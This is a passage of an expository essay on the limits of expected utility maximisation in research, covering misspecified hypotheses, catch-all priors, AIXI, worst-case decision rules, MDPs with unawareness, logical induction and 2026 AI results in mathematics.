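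If the true function is not among a scientist's candidates, her probabilities for them still have to add up to one, so they concentrate on whichever candidate fits the data least badly. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for *Salmonella*. She thinks each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this result was one in 10 billion if the kitchen takes precautions and one in 3,125 if it doesn't. If she started with equal probabilities, she is now 99.99997 per cent sure that the kitchen is at fault. But the result fits that hypothesis badly too, and she hasn't considered that her test strips might be contaminated.

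Conditionalisation only compares the candidates with one another, so the inspector can become almost certain of a hypothesis that fits badly. If the evidence had zero probability under every candidate, $P(E)$ would be zero and the theorem would give her no new probabilities.

### Acting on a false causal model

The inspector only has to form a belief, but a researcher also chooses which evidence to collect, based on beliefs that may be false. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent in this position.

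The agent's world consists of variables, one of which is her utility. Some variables take their values from outside the system, by a chance process whose probabilities she knows. Each of the others has an equation that fixes its value given the rest, and the set of these equations is a *causal model*. In each period she performs an act, which sets some variables to values she chooses and lets her observe some of the results. The same causal model is true throughout, but she doesn't know which one it is, so she assigns probabilities to the models she considers possible.

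She also has fallback beliefs, in case she observes something that is impossible under all of those models. Halpern and colleagues represent these beliefs with a *conditional probability system*, which supplies new probabilities even after an event that had probability zero. She does not expect to need the fallback beliefs, so they do not affect her choices until such an event occurs.

The value of an act $a$ to an agent with beliefs $\mu$ is

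$$V(a,\mu) = \sum_{M,\,u} \mu(M)\,\pi(u)\left[\,U(M^a,u) + \delta \max_{a'} V(a',\mu')\right]$$

Here $M$ is a causal model, $u$ is a set of values for the outside variables, and $\pi(u)$ is the probability of $u$. $U(M^a,u)$ is the immediate payoff of the act if $M$ is true. The other term in the brackets is the value of the same problem in the next period, after the agent has updated her beliefs to $\mu'$. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is how much she cares about the future. The formula therefore includes both payoff and information, as in Good's theorem. But the sum includes only the models she considers possible, whereas the true model determines what she sees, so she gives an act no credit for its chance of proving all her models wrong.

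An agent is in a *steady state* when its act is optimal given its beliefs and no result the act can actually produce would change those beliefs. The agent then repeats the act forever.

### The tribe that never misses a ritual

Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn because its members are certain that the sun will not rise otherwise. In the true model the sun rises either way, so the two models differ only in what they predict for a morning without the ritual. Under the tribe's model, performing the ritual is worth 9 a day and skipping it is worth 0. So the tribe performs it, the sun rises as predicted, and the belief doesn't change. A laboratory that always heats its samples in argon, because its staff are certain that air would ruin them, is in the same position if air is harmless.

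Even if the tribe gave the truth some probability, it might not test it. Suppose a sunrise is worth 10 and performing the ritual subtracts 1, which fits the payoffs of 9 and 0. Skipping the ritual once would either free the tribe from it for good or lose them one day's sunrise. With a discount factor of 0.9, the test is worth making only if they give the truth a probability of more than 47 per cent. With a factor of 0.99, the threshold is about 8 per cent. So an agent who has listed the truth may also stop inquiring if she is impatient enough. Sufficient patience would lead the tribe to make the test unless they gave the truth zero probability.

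Such certainty may be fairly common. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Neil Bramley and others, who argue that people hold a single causal hypothesis at a time and revise it by small changes.

A false certainty does less lasting harm if acting on it happens to test it well. In another example, a colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras and expects the snakes to disappear. Residents breed cobras for the money, the number of snakes rises, and he has to abandon his model. He then adopts the true model, but only because Halpern and colleagues included it in his fallback beliefs. Expected utility theory does not specify what those beliefs should be.

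### The agent who keeps switching

The tribe's world involves no chance. Halpern and colleagues prove that in such worlds an agent eventually reaches a steady state if her beliefs, including her fallback beliefs, cover the true model. When chance plays a part, an agent whose models exclude the truth may never settle. Suppose an agent chooses "right" or "left" in each period, and each act either succeeds or fails. She considers only two models, R and L.

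| Model | Chance that right succeeds | Chance that left succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| R | 75% | 50% |
| L | 50% | 75% |
| The truth | 50% | 50% |

If she thinks R more probable, she chooses right. It succeeds only half the time, as L predicts, so L becomes more probable. Each success multiplies the odds of R against L by 1.5 and each failure halves them, so a success and a failure together multiply them by 0.75. If she starts 80 per cent sure of R, five successes and five failures lower her confidence in it to just under 50 per cent. She then switches to left, which also succeeds half the time, as R predicts, so R becomes more probable again and she eventually switches back. Both models allow any sequence of successes and failures, so she never rules out either and keeps switching for ever.

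The switching does not reduce her successes here, since the two acts are equally good. But she is always too optimistic, because she expects the act that looks better to succeed at least 62.5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 periods she would expect at least 625 successes and get about 500, a shortfall of roughly eight standard deviations. An outside statistician would notice this at once, but the agent has no reason to check, because she is certain that either R or L is true. If she had given the true model even a 1 per cent chance, she would eventually have come to favour it, since her results would tend to support it over R whenever she chose right and over L whenever she chose left.

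The tribe and this agent both maximise expected utility correctly. Doing so stops the tribe's inquiry, because the act with the highest expected utility tests nothing. It also keeps the agent's inquiry from settling, because each act produces evidence against the belief that led her to choose it.

### How often scientists leave out the theory that wins

These examples are invented. How often real scientists are in this position is an empirical question. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that in fundamental science they usually are.

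1. Scientists often accept a theory by elimination. They compare the available theories, reject all but one, and believe the survivor.
2. Elimination is reliable only if they have considered all the serious rivals.
3. In the past they repeatedly failed to do so. They had not thought of a very different theory that the evidence of the time supported equally well, and that later scientists accepted.
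4. Today's scientists are probably in the same position.
5. We should therefore not believe today's fundamental theories about remote parts of nature, however useful they are.

Stanford's argument only requires rivals that fit the evidence so far, not all possible evidence, as long as such rivals keep turning up. His encyclopedia entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, gives the example of mechanics, where the evidence available to Aristotle's followers also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton. His most detailed cases come from the study of heredity. Darwin thought that parents' features directly caused those of their offspring, and did not consider that some hereditary material might cause both. Francis Galton did not consider that this material might carry information about organs without itself turning into them. August Weismann did not conceive of a way for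 specialised cells to keep a full copy of it.

Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, objects that Stanford's sample is biased. Stanford's detailed cases are all theories that scientists later gave up, and we would expect each of those to have had an overlooked rival whether or not current theories have any. Nobody can add a case known to have had no overlooked rival. Ruhmkorff compares this to estimating how common tigers are without ever being able to say that a place has none. He thinks the cases support only the weaker claim that when scientists abandon a theory, its successor is much more likely to be a new theory than one they had already considered and rejected.

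Other critics, whose objection Ruhmkorff defends, say that Stanford's cases show the limits of individual scientists, not of science as a whole. Darwin, Galton and Weismann worked in a small field over about 25 years, and their successors found the missing theories fairly soon. A larger community with more time may do better. In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén argues that the chance of an overlooked rival depends on how the scientific community is organised and how long the theory has gone without a known rival.

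Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that scientists fail to think of later theories but denies that this undermines what they know. Physicists have held very different theories of the electron, yet they all believed in negative charge, which they could manipulate in experiments. He expects such knowledge to survive changes of theory and calls Stanford's argument a red herring. Magnus (2009) disagrees because he thinks unconceived alternatives help explain why science falls short when it does.

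Ruhmkorff's weaker claim is enough to create a problem for the maximising model. If the laboratory's theory fails, the true theory is probably one to which it had given no probability. Chakravartty's point makes the problem less serious, since a false theory can predict the results of familiar experiments well. It helps least with experiments under new conditions, which laboratories often choose because nobody has tested the theory there.

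### Reserving probability for "none of the above"

One repair, which the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed in 1970, is to reserve some probability for a *catch-all hypothesis*, which is that none of the listed theories is true. The agent is then no longer certain of something false. But Bayes's theorem also requires the catch-all's *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true, and the catch-all makes no predictions from which to calculate it.

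Suppose the inspector gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1 and splits the rest equally between her two hypotheses. After five positive tests, the catch-all's probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.999, depending on the likelihood she invents for it. Shimony himself advised against giving the catch-all a numerical prior.

The gap affects choices as well as beliefs. Suppose the laboratory adds a "neither rule" column to its first table. Refining compound C still has a utility of 25, because C is a known compound, but A and B could turn out to have any utility from 0 to 100. The expected utilities then become ranges:

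| Act | No doubt about the rules | 10% chance that neither holds | 30% chance that neither holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesise A | 30 | 27 to 37 | 21 to 51 |
| Synthesise B | 34 | 30.6 to 40.6 | 23.8 to 53.8 |
| Refine C | 25 | 25 | 25 |

With a 10 per cent doubt, the laboratory can reject C but can't choose between A and B. With a 30 per cent doubt, it can't reject anything. It could estimate the size of the doubt from its record, for instance by counting how often all its theories have failed in the past. Halpern and colleagues take a similar approach when they extend their model to agents who expect surprises. The laboratory has much less evidence for estimating the missing utilities. If it guesses them, it is still maximising expected utility, but the guesses may determine its choice. Without those guesses, it can't use expected utility to decide what to do.

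### Adding hypotheses as they arrive

Wenmackers and Romeijn's theory, *open-minded Bayesianism*, gives the catch-all no definite prior or likelihood. The agent normally reasons as if one of her listed hypotheses were true. When somebody proposes a new one, she takes it out of the catch-all, gives it a prior retroactively, keeps the probabilities of the old hypotheses in the same proportions to one another, and recalculates everything from the evidence she already has.

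This works well for the inspector. If her strips are contaminated, five positive results were certain. With equal priors, that hypothesis is now 3,125 times as probable as the hypothesis that the kitchen takes no precautions, and she can work this out without assigning a probability to the catch-all. But the result only compares the two hypotheses. Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge that their theory specifies what the agent should believe only on the supposition that the truth is on her current list.

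Sterkenburg and de Heide found another problem. An open-minded agent may fail to converge on the truth even after she has listed it. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and this hypothesis is on her list. She keeps adding new hypotheses, each of which predicts with certainty that the next toss will land tails, and she gives each one a probability of 15 per cent. Each time, she puts the chance of tails at 15 per cent or more, when it is really 10 per cent. They grant that real scientists would not keep adding hypotheses so mindlessly once they had a good one.

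Their own version restores convergence by limiting the total prior probability available to new hypotheses and giving them no credit for fitting old data. This blocks theories tailored to past results. But the inspector could then count only new tests as evidence that the strips were contaminated, even though the five positive results gave her the idea.

None of these versions includes a rule for choosing acts. Between new ideas, an agent could maximise expected utility in the ordinary way, using her current list. But neither conditionalisation nor maximisation produces the change from one list to the next.

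### A prior over every computable hypothesis

A more ambitious repair is to start with every hypothesis that a computer program could express. Ray Solomonoff's *universal prior*, proposed in the 1960s, gives each of these hypotheses some probability, with more for those that shorter programs can express. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined such a prior with expected utility to define AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected future reward. If the world is computable, AIXI gives the truth a positive probability from the beginning. No computer can run AIXI, so it is an ideal to compare real agents with.

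The length of a program depends on the programming language, and so does the prior. The choice of language hardly matters in the long run for an agent that only makes predictions, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can matter a great deal for an agent that acts.

For any computable policy, such as always refining compound C, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves exactly like an ordinary universal mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward for ever once the agent departs from it. They combine the two into a *dogmatic prior*, with weight $\tfrac{1}{2}$ on the punishing environment and $\varepsilon/2$ on the ordinary mixture. This is still a universal prior, since every computable environment keeps some weight. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is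 about 99 per cent sure that any departure would be punished for ever, so it values a departure at less than 0.01. It will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. While it follows the policy, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so its 99 per cent confidence never changes.

The agent faces the same problem as the tribe, even though it has given the truth a positive probability. Being more patient would not help it, because the threatened punishment also lasts for ever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

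Leike and Hutter regard the dogmatic prior as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They show that some universal priors are disastrous, not that most are. They also note that an expected utility maximiser does learn to act optimally if it considers only environments in which no mistake is permanent and looks further and further ahead over time. Laboratories often meet the first condition, since a failed batch may set the work back by only a month, but they meet the second less often because grants run out.

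The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, the rule that Chaudhry and colleagues used to choose molecules. Leike and Hutter discuss another method, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever the programming language, but which sometimes has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Unlike AIXI, an agent forced to explore in this way is not an expected utility maximiser in the full sense, because it sometimes chooses an act that has lower expected utility than another, given its own probabilities and utilities.

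### Planning for the worst

The remaining approach is to give up the single prior. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the standard version in 1989. Their agent has a set $C$ of priors and judges each act by the prior in the set that is worst for it:

$$V(a) = \min_{P \in C} \sum_s P(s)\,u(o(a,s))$$

They proved that an agent chooses as if she were following this rule if she satisfies a weakened form of Independence, likes to hedge between uncertain acts, and meets some other, more standard conditions. The rule accounts for the oil trader's choices, since she can judge each oil bet by the probability that is worst for it.

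It also gives the laboratory an answer when it has no values for the blanks in its table, because the laboratory can compare the bottom ends of the ranges. With a 10 per cent doubt about its rules, the laboratory makes B, which has a worst case of 30.6. With a 30 per cent doubt, B's worst case falls to 23.8, so the laboratory refines C instead. It switches at a doubt of about 26 per cent. For a single choice, the more the laboratory suspects that its theories are wrong, the less willing it is to try anything new. That may be sensible for a drug trial, but it seems a poor general policy for research.

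*Infra-Bayesianism*, which the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel from 2020, applies worst-case reasoning to learning over time. It is meant for agents too small to contain a full model of their world. A hypothesis can cover part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it could be the claim that every compound in a certain family superconducts above 50 K, with no prediction of how far above. The hypothesis corresponds to the set of all probability distributions that fit the claim, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst case across that set. If the claim is true, the set includes the true distribution, even though the agent has no complete theory. Under suitable conditions, including that early mistakes are reversible, the agent can learn to do at least as well as the claim guarantees.

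This is probably the most direct answer to misspecification, because a partial claim can be true when every detailed theory on the list is false. But neither worst-case rule maximises expected utility, even though both use probabilities and utilities. An agent who follows either rule may judge one act by one prior and a rival act by another, so there may be no single probability function that fits all her choices. She also still needs a list of acts to compare.

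## When the goal is known but the means have not been thought of

Every rule described so far needs a list of acts to compare, and a mathematician trying to prove a famous conjecture has no useful list. She knows that the outcomes that matter are having a proof and not having one, she knows what a proof would be worth to her, and she could recognise one if she saw it. The only thing missing from her decision table is the act that would produce a proof, which she has not thought of.

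In principle the mathematician could write down every row, because a proof is a string of symbols. But an alphabet of 50 characters allows about 10<sup>1,699</sup> strings of 1,000 characters, and nearly all of them are nonsense. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, note that every proof technique could be described in English, so her possible acts are a subset of all English texts. But she does not think of herself as searching through texts, and for practical purposes she is unaware of an act until she has singled it out.

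### An act for finding acts

Halpern, Rong and Saxena start from the *Markov decision process* (MDP), a standard model of choices made in sequence. The agent is always in one of several situations. Each act has some probability of taking her from her present situation to each of the others, and each move brings a reward. Earlier algorithms can learn to do almost as well as possible without knowing the probabilities or rewards in advance, but they require the agent to know which acts are available. One of them, RMAX, assumes that every untried act earns the highest possible reward. The agent therefore tries these acts, and after enough trials the observed results replace the assumption.

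In the new model the agent knows only some of the acts and has *awareness of unawareness*, the belief that there are acts or outcomes she has not conceived. The model gives her one extra act, *explore*, which leaves her situation unchanged but may reveal a new act. A chess player, for example, explores by thinking. Exploring can bring a penalty when it reveals nothing and a reward when it reveals a new act.

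A function $D(j,t)$ describes how good she is at finding acts. It is the probability that her $t$-th try finds a new act, if $j$ acts remain to be found and the earlier tries all failed.

With these two additions, the mathematician can calculate the expected utility of looking for a proof without knowing what the proof is. Suppose she is sure that one exists, that finding it would give her 10,000 units of utility, and that each try takes away 1 unit. If her chances never rise from one try to the next, she should keep trying as long as $D(1,t)$ is above one in 10,000.

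### When the search is sure to succeed

Halpern, Rong and Saxena wanted to know when such an agent can learn *near-optimal play*. This means that her average reward per step eventually comes as close as she likes, with a probability as high as she likes, to the best average that anyone could get with all the acts. They proved that the answer depends on the sum

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} D(1,t)$$

If the sum is infinite, an extension of RMAX called URMAX learns to play near-optimally. If the sum is finite and no single try is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play.

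The impossibility result also requires that at least one act is missing and that the highest possible reward is more than the agent can get with the acts she knows. She must also know of at least two situations. If there is only one, the sum of $D(j,t)$ must be finite instead, where $j$ is the number of missing acts. The result holds even if she knows how many acts there are and the reward for the best one, like a mathematician who knows exactly what a proof that P ≠ NP would be worth.

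Both halves of the theorem assume that acts do not become harder to find when there are more of them. Halpern, Rong and Saxena give an example where this assumption fails, in which $D(j,t) = 1/(t+j)$ and the best of $j$ acts has a reward of $j$. An agent can find all the acts if she knows an upper limit on their number, but otherwise she can never rule out that she is missing an act with ten times the reward of her best so far.

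Their main example has one situation and two acts. The agent knows one act, the other pays more, and $D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)^2$. The probability that she has found nothing after $t$ tries is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{k}{k+1}\cdot\frac{k+2}{k+1} = \frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$$

because nearly all the factors cancel. This is 75 per cent after one try, 54.5 per cent after ten and 50.00005 per cent after a million. It never falls to one half, so her expected reward can never pass the midpoint between what the two acts pay.

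As long as each probability is below one, the sum is infinite exactly when the chance of failing for ever is zero. The agent can thus rely on learning near-optimal play only if she is certain to find the missing act eventually. How long she must wait depends on how fast the sum grows:

| Probability of success on try *t* | How the sum grows | Tries for a 90% chance of success | Tries for a 99% chance |
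|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 every time | like *t* | 22 | 44 |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | like ln *t* | 9 | 99 |
| about 1/(*t* ln 2*t*) | like ln ln *t* | 511 | 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | stays below 0.65 | never | never |

With a constant probability, each tenfold cut in the risk of failure takes about 22 more tries. With 1/(*t* + 1), it takes ten times as many tries as before. In the third row success is still certain in the end, but reaching a 99 per cent chance of it would take about 20 quadrillion years at a million tries a second. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) show in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* that the agent can learn near-optimal play in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the quantities involved) if and only if the sum grows at least as fast as a multiple of ln *t*. The second row only just meets this condition.

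The theory has been applied to a humanoid robot that had to learn to walk. Most sequences of joint movements make the robot fall over. But the list of sequences is finite once the designers divide time and movement into small steps, so random testing has a constant chance of finding a useful one. The robot found several gaits, including backward ones and some that do not resemble human walking.

A constant probability of success may be too small to help the mathematician. If one string of 1,000 characters is a proof, then typing such strings at random has a constant chance of about 10<sup>−1,699</sup> of finding it. Over unlimited attempts these chances add up to infinity, so random typing meets the condition of the theorem. Near-optimal play is also defined by the average reward over an unlimited future, which no finite delay affects, even one of many centuries. The theorem identifies searches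 that would fail even with unlimited time, but it is a poor guide to which of the others are practical.

Searching can also maximise expected utility where the theorem offers no guarantee. With $D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)^2$, a proof worth 10,000 and a cost of 1 per try, the mathematician should make about 99 tries before giving up. This gives her a 49.5 per cent chance of success at a cost of at most 99.

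### Where the discovery probabilities come from

The model takes $D$ as given, but a researcher does not know it. This is a serious objection because URMAX needs $D$ to determine when to stop exploring. In a problem with one situation, an agent who wants to be 99 per cent sure of not missing an act explores until the probabilities of success on each try add up to about 4.6. If she believes each try has a 10 per cent chance of success, she stops after 47 failures. But if the probability on try *t* is really 1/(*t* + 1)², there is still a 51 per cent chance that she has missed an act.

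She can't settle the matter by experience either. Suppose her chance of success on try *t* is 1/(*t* + 1) for the first million tries, and after that either keeps following that formula or drops to 1/(*t* + 1)². The sum of these chances is infinite in the first case and finite in the second, but her first million failures would look the same in both.

Halpern, Rong and Saxena describe $D$ as the agent's subjective probability, which suggests a Bayesian reply. She can average over what she does not know. Suppose she thinks that every try has the same chance of success, but has no idea what that chance is and treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $t-1$ failures, her probability of success on the next try is then 1/(*t* + 1), as in the second row of the table. Now suppose that she also gives a probability of one half to the possibility that her methods could never find the proof.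 Her probability of having found nothing after $t$ tries becomes

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{t+1} = \frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$$

which is exactly the formula in the main example. After 98 failures she would be 99 per cent sure that her methods will never work.

This also gives a better reason for $D$ to fall over time. A mathematician who keeps failing can lose confidence in her methods. The paper's reason is that she comes to believe that no proof exists, but that can't lower $D(1,t)$, which already supposes that there is something to find.

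On the Bayesian reply, discovery can still be modelled as maximisation, but the theorem offers much less reassurance. Few mathematicians could honestly give zero probability to never finding a particular proof, and for the rest the sum is finite. They can still calculate whether another month of trying is worthwhile, but the answer depends on a prior about their own abilities. Those abilities also change. Halpern, Rong and Saxena mention that it may make sense to have several explore acts, and for a mathematician one might be learning a technique from another field.

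### Why an ideal Bayesian would have nothing to prove

The mathematician's ignorance also differs from the laboratory's in that thinking alone can resolve it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate the difference in *Logical Induction* with a computer running a known program. We might be unsure of its output because we haven't seen the coin toss that decided its input, and looking at the coin would resolve that. Or we might know the input but not have had time to work out what the program does with it. They call this second kind of uncertainty *logical uncertainty*.

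Standard probability theory does not allow logical uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A theorem follows from the axioms, so anyone who is certain of the axioms must be certain of the theorem, whether or not anybody has proved it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, an ideal Bayesian is as certain of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

A theorem is true in every column of a decision table, so an ideal Bayesian is already certain of it. A proof could not change the agent's choice and therefore has no value as information. Such an agent would never have regarded the Riemann hypothesis as an open question, and expected utility theory in its strict form cannot explain why anyone would work on it. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem to a 1950 book by Good, who later proved that free information never lowers expected utility. Savage discussed the problem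 in 1967.

In the same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker requirement in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. B has to be at least as probable as A only once the person has established that A implies B. A mathematician may then be certain of the axioms but only 60 per cent sure of a conjecture that follows from them, so she can learn something from a proof.

Hacking also wanted to weaken the usual argument for the laws of probability. According to that argument, anyone who breaks the laws is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that she considers fair but that together are certain to lose her money. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the standard version is implausibly strict, because a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone who does not know a logical fact that the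 bookmaker knows.

Hacking's proposal permits logical uncertainty, but it doesn't determine how uncertain to be. Before anyone has found a proof, probabilities of 60 per cent and 0.1 per cent may both be allowed. The mathematician needs a probability at that stage, when she is deciding which conjecture to work on.

### A market in theorems

*Logical induction* is an attempt to define reasonable probabilities for mathematical sentences before there is a proof. It treats a sentence's probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true.

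- **A market.** On each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and $1 for every sentence.
- **A deductive process.** This is a slow source of established theorems, such as a program that lists everything provable in at most *n* characters on day *n*.
- **Traders.** Each trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at the day's prices. On day *n* its computing time may be no more than some fixed power of *n*.

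A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of true and false that the established theorems have not yet ruled out. The market is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits it.

For example, suppose a conjecture costs 40 cents and its negation 50 cents. A trader who knows nothing about the conjecture can buy one share of each for 90 cents and be sure of getting a dollar back. If such gaps kept appearing in the reasoner's prices, the trader's profits would grow forever, so a logical inductor's prices for a sentence and its negation must come to add up to a dollar. Prices in an ordinary prediction market that paid only when someone proved a sentence would not have to do so. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, they would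 measure whether a sentence is provable. Logical inductors can give probabilities above zero even to sentences that nobody could ever prove.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce such prices. If a trader's orders change smoothly with the prices, there are always some prices that leave it no profitable bet. The program combines more and more traders into one and finds such prices for the combined trader. As a result, the price of each sentence settles down, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, their prices approach $1, often long before the deductive process reaches the proofs. If no fast method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

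These results show that unproved mathematical statements can have reasonable probabilities, which removes an objection in principle to using expected utility in mathematics. But they give the mathematician little help in choosing what to do. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their program is "not a decision-making algorithm". Nobody can direct it to concentrate on one conjecture, it is far too slow to use, and there is no computable bound on how soon its prices become good. A reasoner could even change all the prices on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor, so the criterion does not constrain the price of an unsettled conjecture this year. The mathematician could use a good price to decide whether to try to prove the conjecture or refute it, but she would still have to think of the proof.

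### Deciding how long to think

Thinking takes time, so a maximiser should treat it as an act and count that time against it. Savage asked in 1967 for an extension of probability theory that would allow for this. This is difficult because working out whether to think is itself thinking, and so also takes time.

Suppose an hour of the mathematician's time is worth 1. She could spend five hours comparing two methods of proof, and the better choice would gain her 8 on average, for a net benefit of 3. If she first spends two hours estimating that gain, the net benefit falls to 1. If she also spends two hours deciding whether to make the estimate, it falls to −1, and she would have done better to pick a method at random. The economist Barton Lipman titled his 1991 paper on this regress *How to decide how to decide how to...*.

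The regress would add only 11 per cent to the time if each level of deliberation took a tenth as long as the one below it. But nobody can carry out infinitely many levels, so at some point the mathematician has to follow a habit or a rule that she has not checked by maximising. AI researchers have built programs that estimate the value of each further computation before performing it, but these programs also need a procedure for making the estimate.

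A researcher can maximise expected utility among the options she has decided to consider, using as much thought as she has decided to spend. But she did not make all of those decisions by maximising, so not all of research is maximisation.

### The mathematics of 2026

Despite these difficulties, the results of 2026 show that searching for an unknown means to a known goal can succeed even in cases that aren't simple.

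On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the solution breaks down, in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is about a century of work for one agent if they all worked throughout. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the result massive but "not without controversy".

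In October OpenAI released 372 more results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 open problems. Of the 372 results, 63 per cent fully solve the problem and another 27 per cent solve special cases. Each took about three hours of ordinary computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) adds that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the results.

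On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

djbinder wrote in December that AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In the middle of 2025, the headline achievement had been gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Leech and colleagues report that the October results appear to include proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest in all of mathematics. Only 78 of the 372, or 21 per cent, came from finding a single counterexample, which sounds easier.

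Searching for ways to meet a fixed, checkable target has therefore produced major discoveries, including some that mathematicians had sought for more than a century. In general, people can pursue a goal without having already thought of the means.

The same results show how hard it is to estimate $D$. When OpenAI announced ten earlier solutions at the start of August, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many problems it had tried without success. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 5 per cent and mentioned failed attempts on the Millennium problems. A month later OpenAI solved one of them. The October figures give a success rate of about 9 per cent, which Leech and colleagues compare with 45 per cent in an earlier announcement. The chance of success evidently depends on the model and the choice of problems, as well as on the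 number of tries.

Even a reliable figure of 9 per cent for one attempt would not show how many problems the model could solve with more attempts. If every problem had a 9 per cent chance of being solved on each attempt, 25 attempts would solve about 90 per cent of them. But the first attempt would also solve 9 per cent if a tenth of the problems had a 90 per cent chance each time and the model could not solve the rest. In that case, the total would never exceed 10 per cent, however many attempts were made.

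It is also unclear to what extent the systems thought of new means or found new uses for old ones. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Two of OpenAI's solutions used it, on problems that Sauer considered as far apart as they could be. He was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative.

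People may have thought of some of the other methods. Alpöge and Claude settled the Riemann hypothesis together, and the result alone does not show which of them thought of the method.

### Who chose the problems and defined success

In all these cases people had already decided what to look for. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) proposes a crude measure of progress in mathematics, which is the rate at which anyone solves problems from existing lists, such as David Hilbert's and Stephen Smale's. The roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model in October were also already open.

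Making such a list can take a lot of work. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom collected the problems of Paul Erdős, who had stated some of them unclearly. For those, Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each problem before anyone, human or machine, could be said to have solved it.

How a problem is worded can determine what counts as solving it. The official Navier–Stokes problem can be solved by proving a breakdown caused by a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses such a force. Winning the prize did not require settling the separate question of whether a fluid can break down with no outside force.

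A proof checker also made the search much easier. An agent can use Lean to check a proposed proof immediately and with few resources, whereas the superconductor laboratory needs a month of furnace time to test one compound. The checker establishes only that a proof fits the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the original problem.

Mathematicians also want proofs to do more than pass the check. A utility function that rewards only certified proofs would give no extra credit to one that is shorter or easier to understand. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 October results, but expected some to follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas and applied them elsewhere.

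The 2026 results are thus strong evidence about research in which the outcomes and their utilities are settled and only the means have yet to be thought of. They are much weaker evidence about research in which someone must first find a question worth asking. Nobody asked the 10,000 agents to find a better question about fluids than the one on the prize list, and Lean could not have assessed whether a question was better.

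## When the outcomes have not been conceived

People who looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could describe what they hoped to find, but Christopher Columbus could not have described America. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, suppose that he had considered reaching India, turning back, losing some of his ships and ending up at the bottom of the ocean. He had not considered finding a new continent, so he had not given that outcome the probability and utility that expected utility theory requires.

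The economists Karni and Vierø have extended the theory to this kind of ignorance. They first addressed what an agent should believe after such a discovery, and later how she should choose beforehand if she suspects there is something she has not thought of.

### Making room for a discovery

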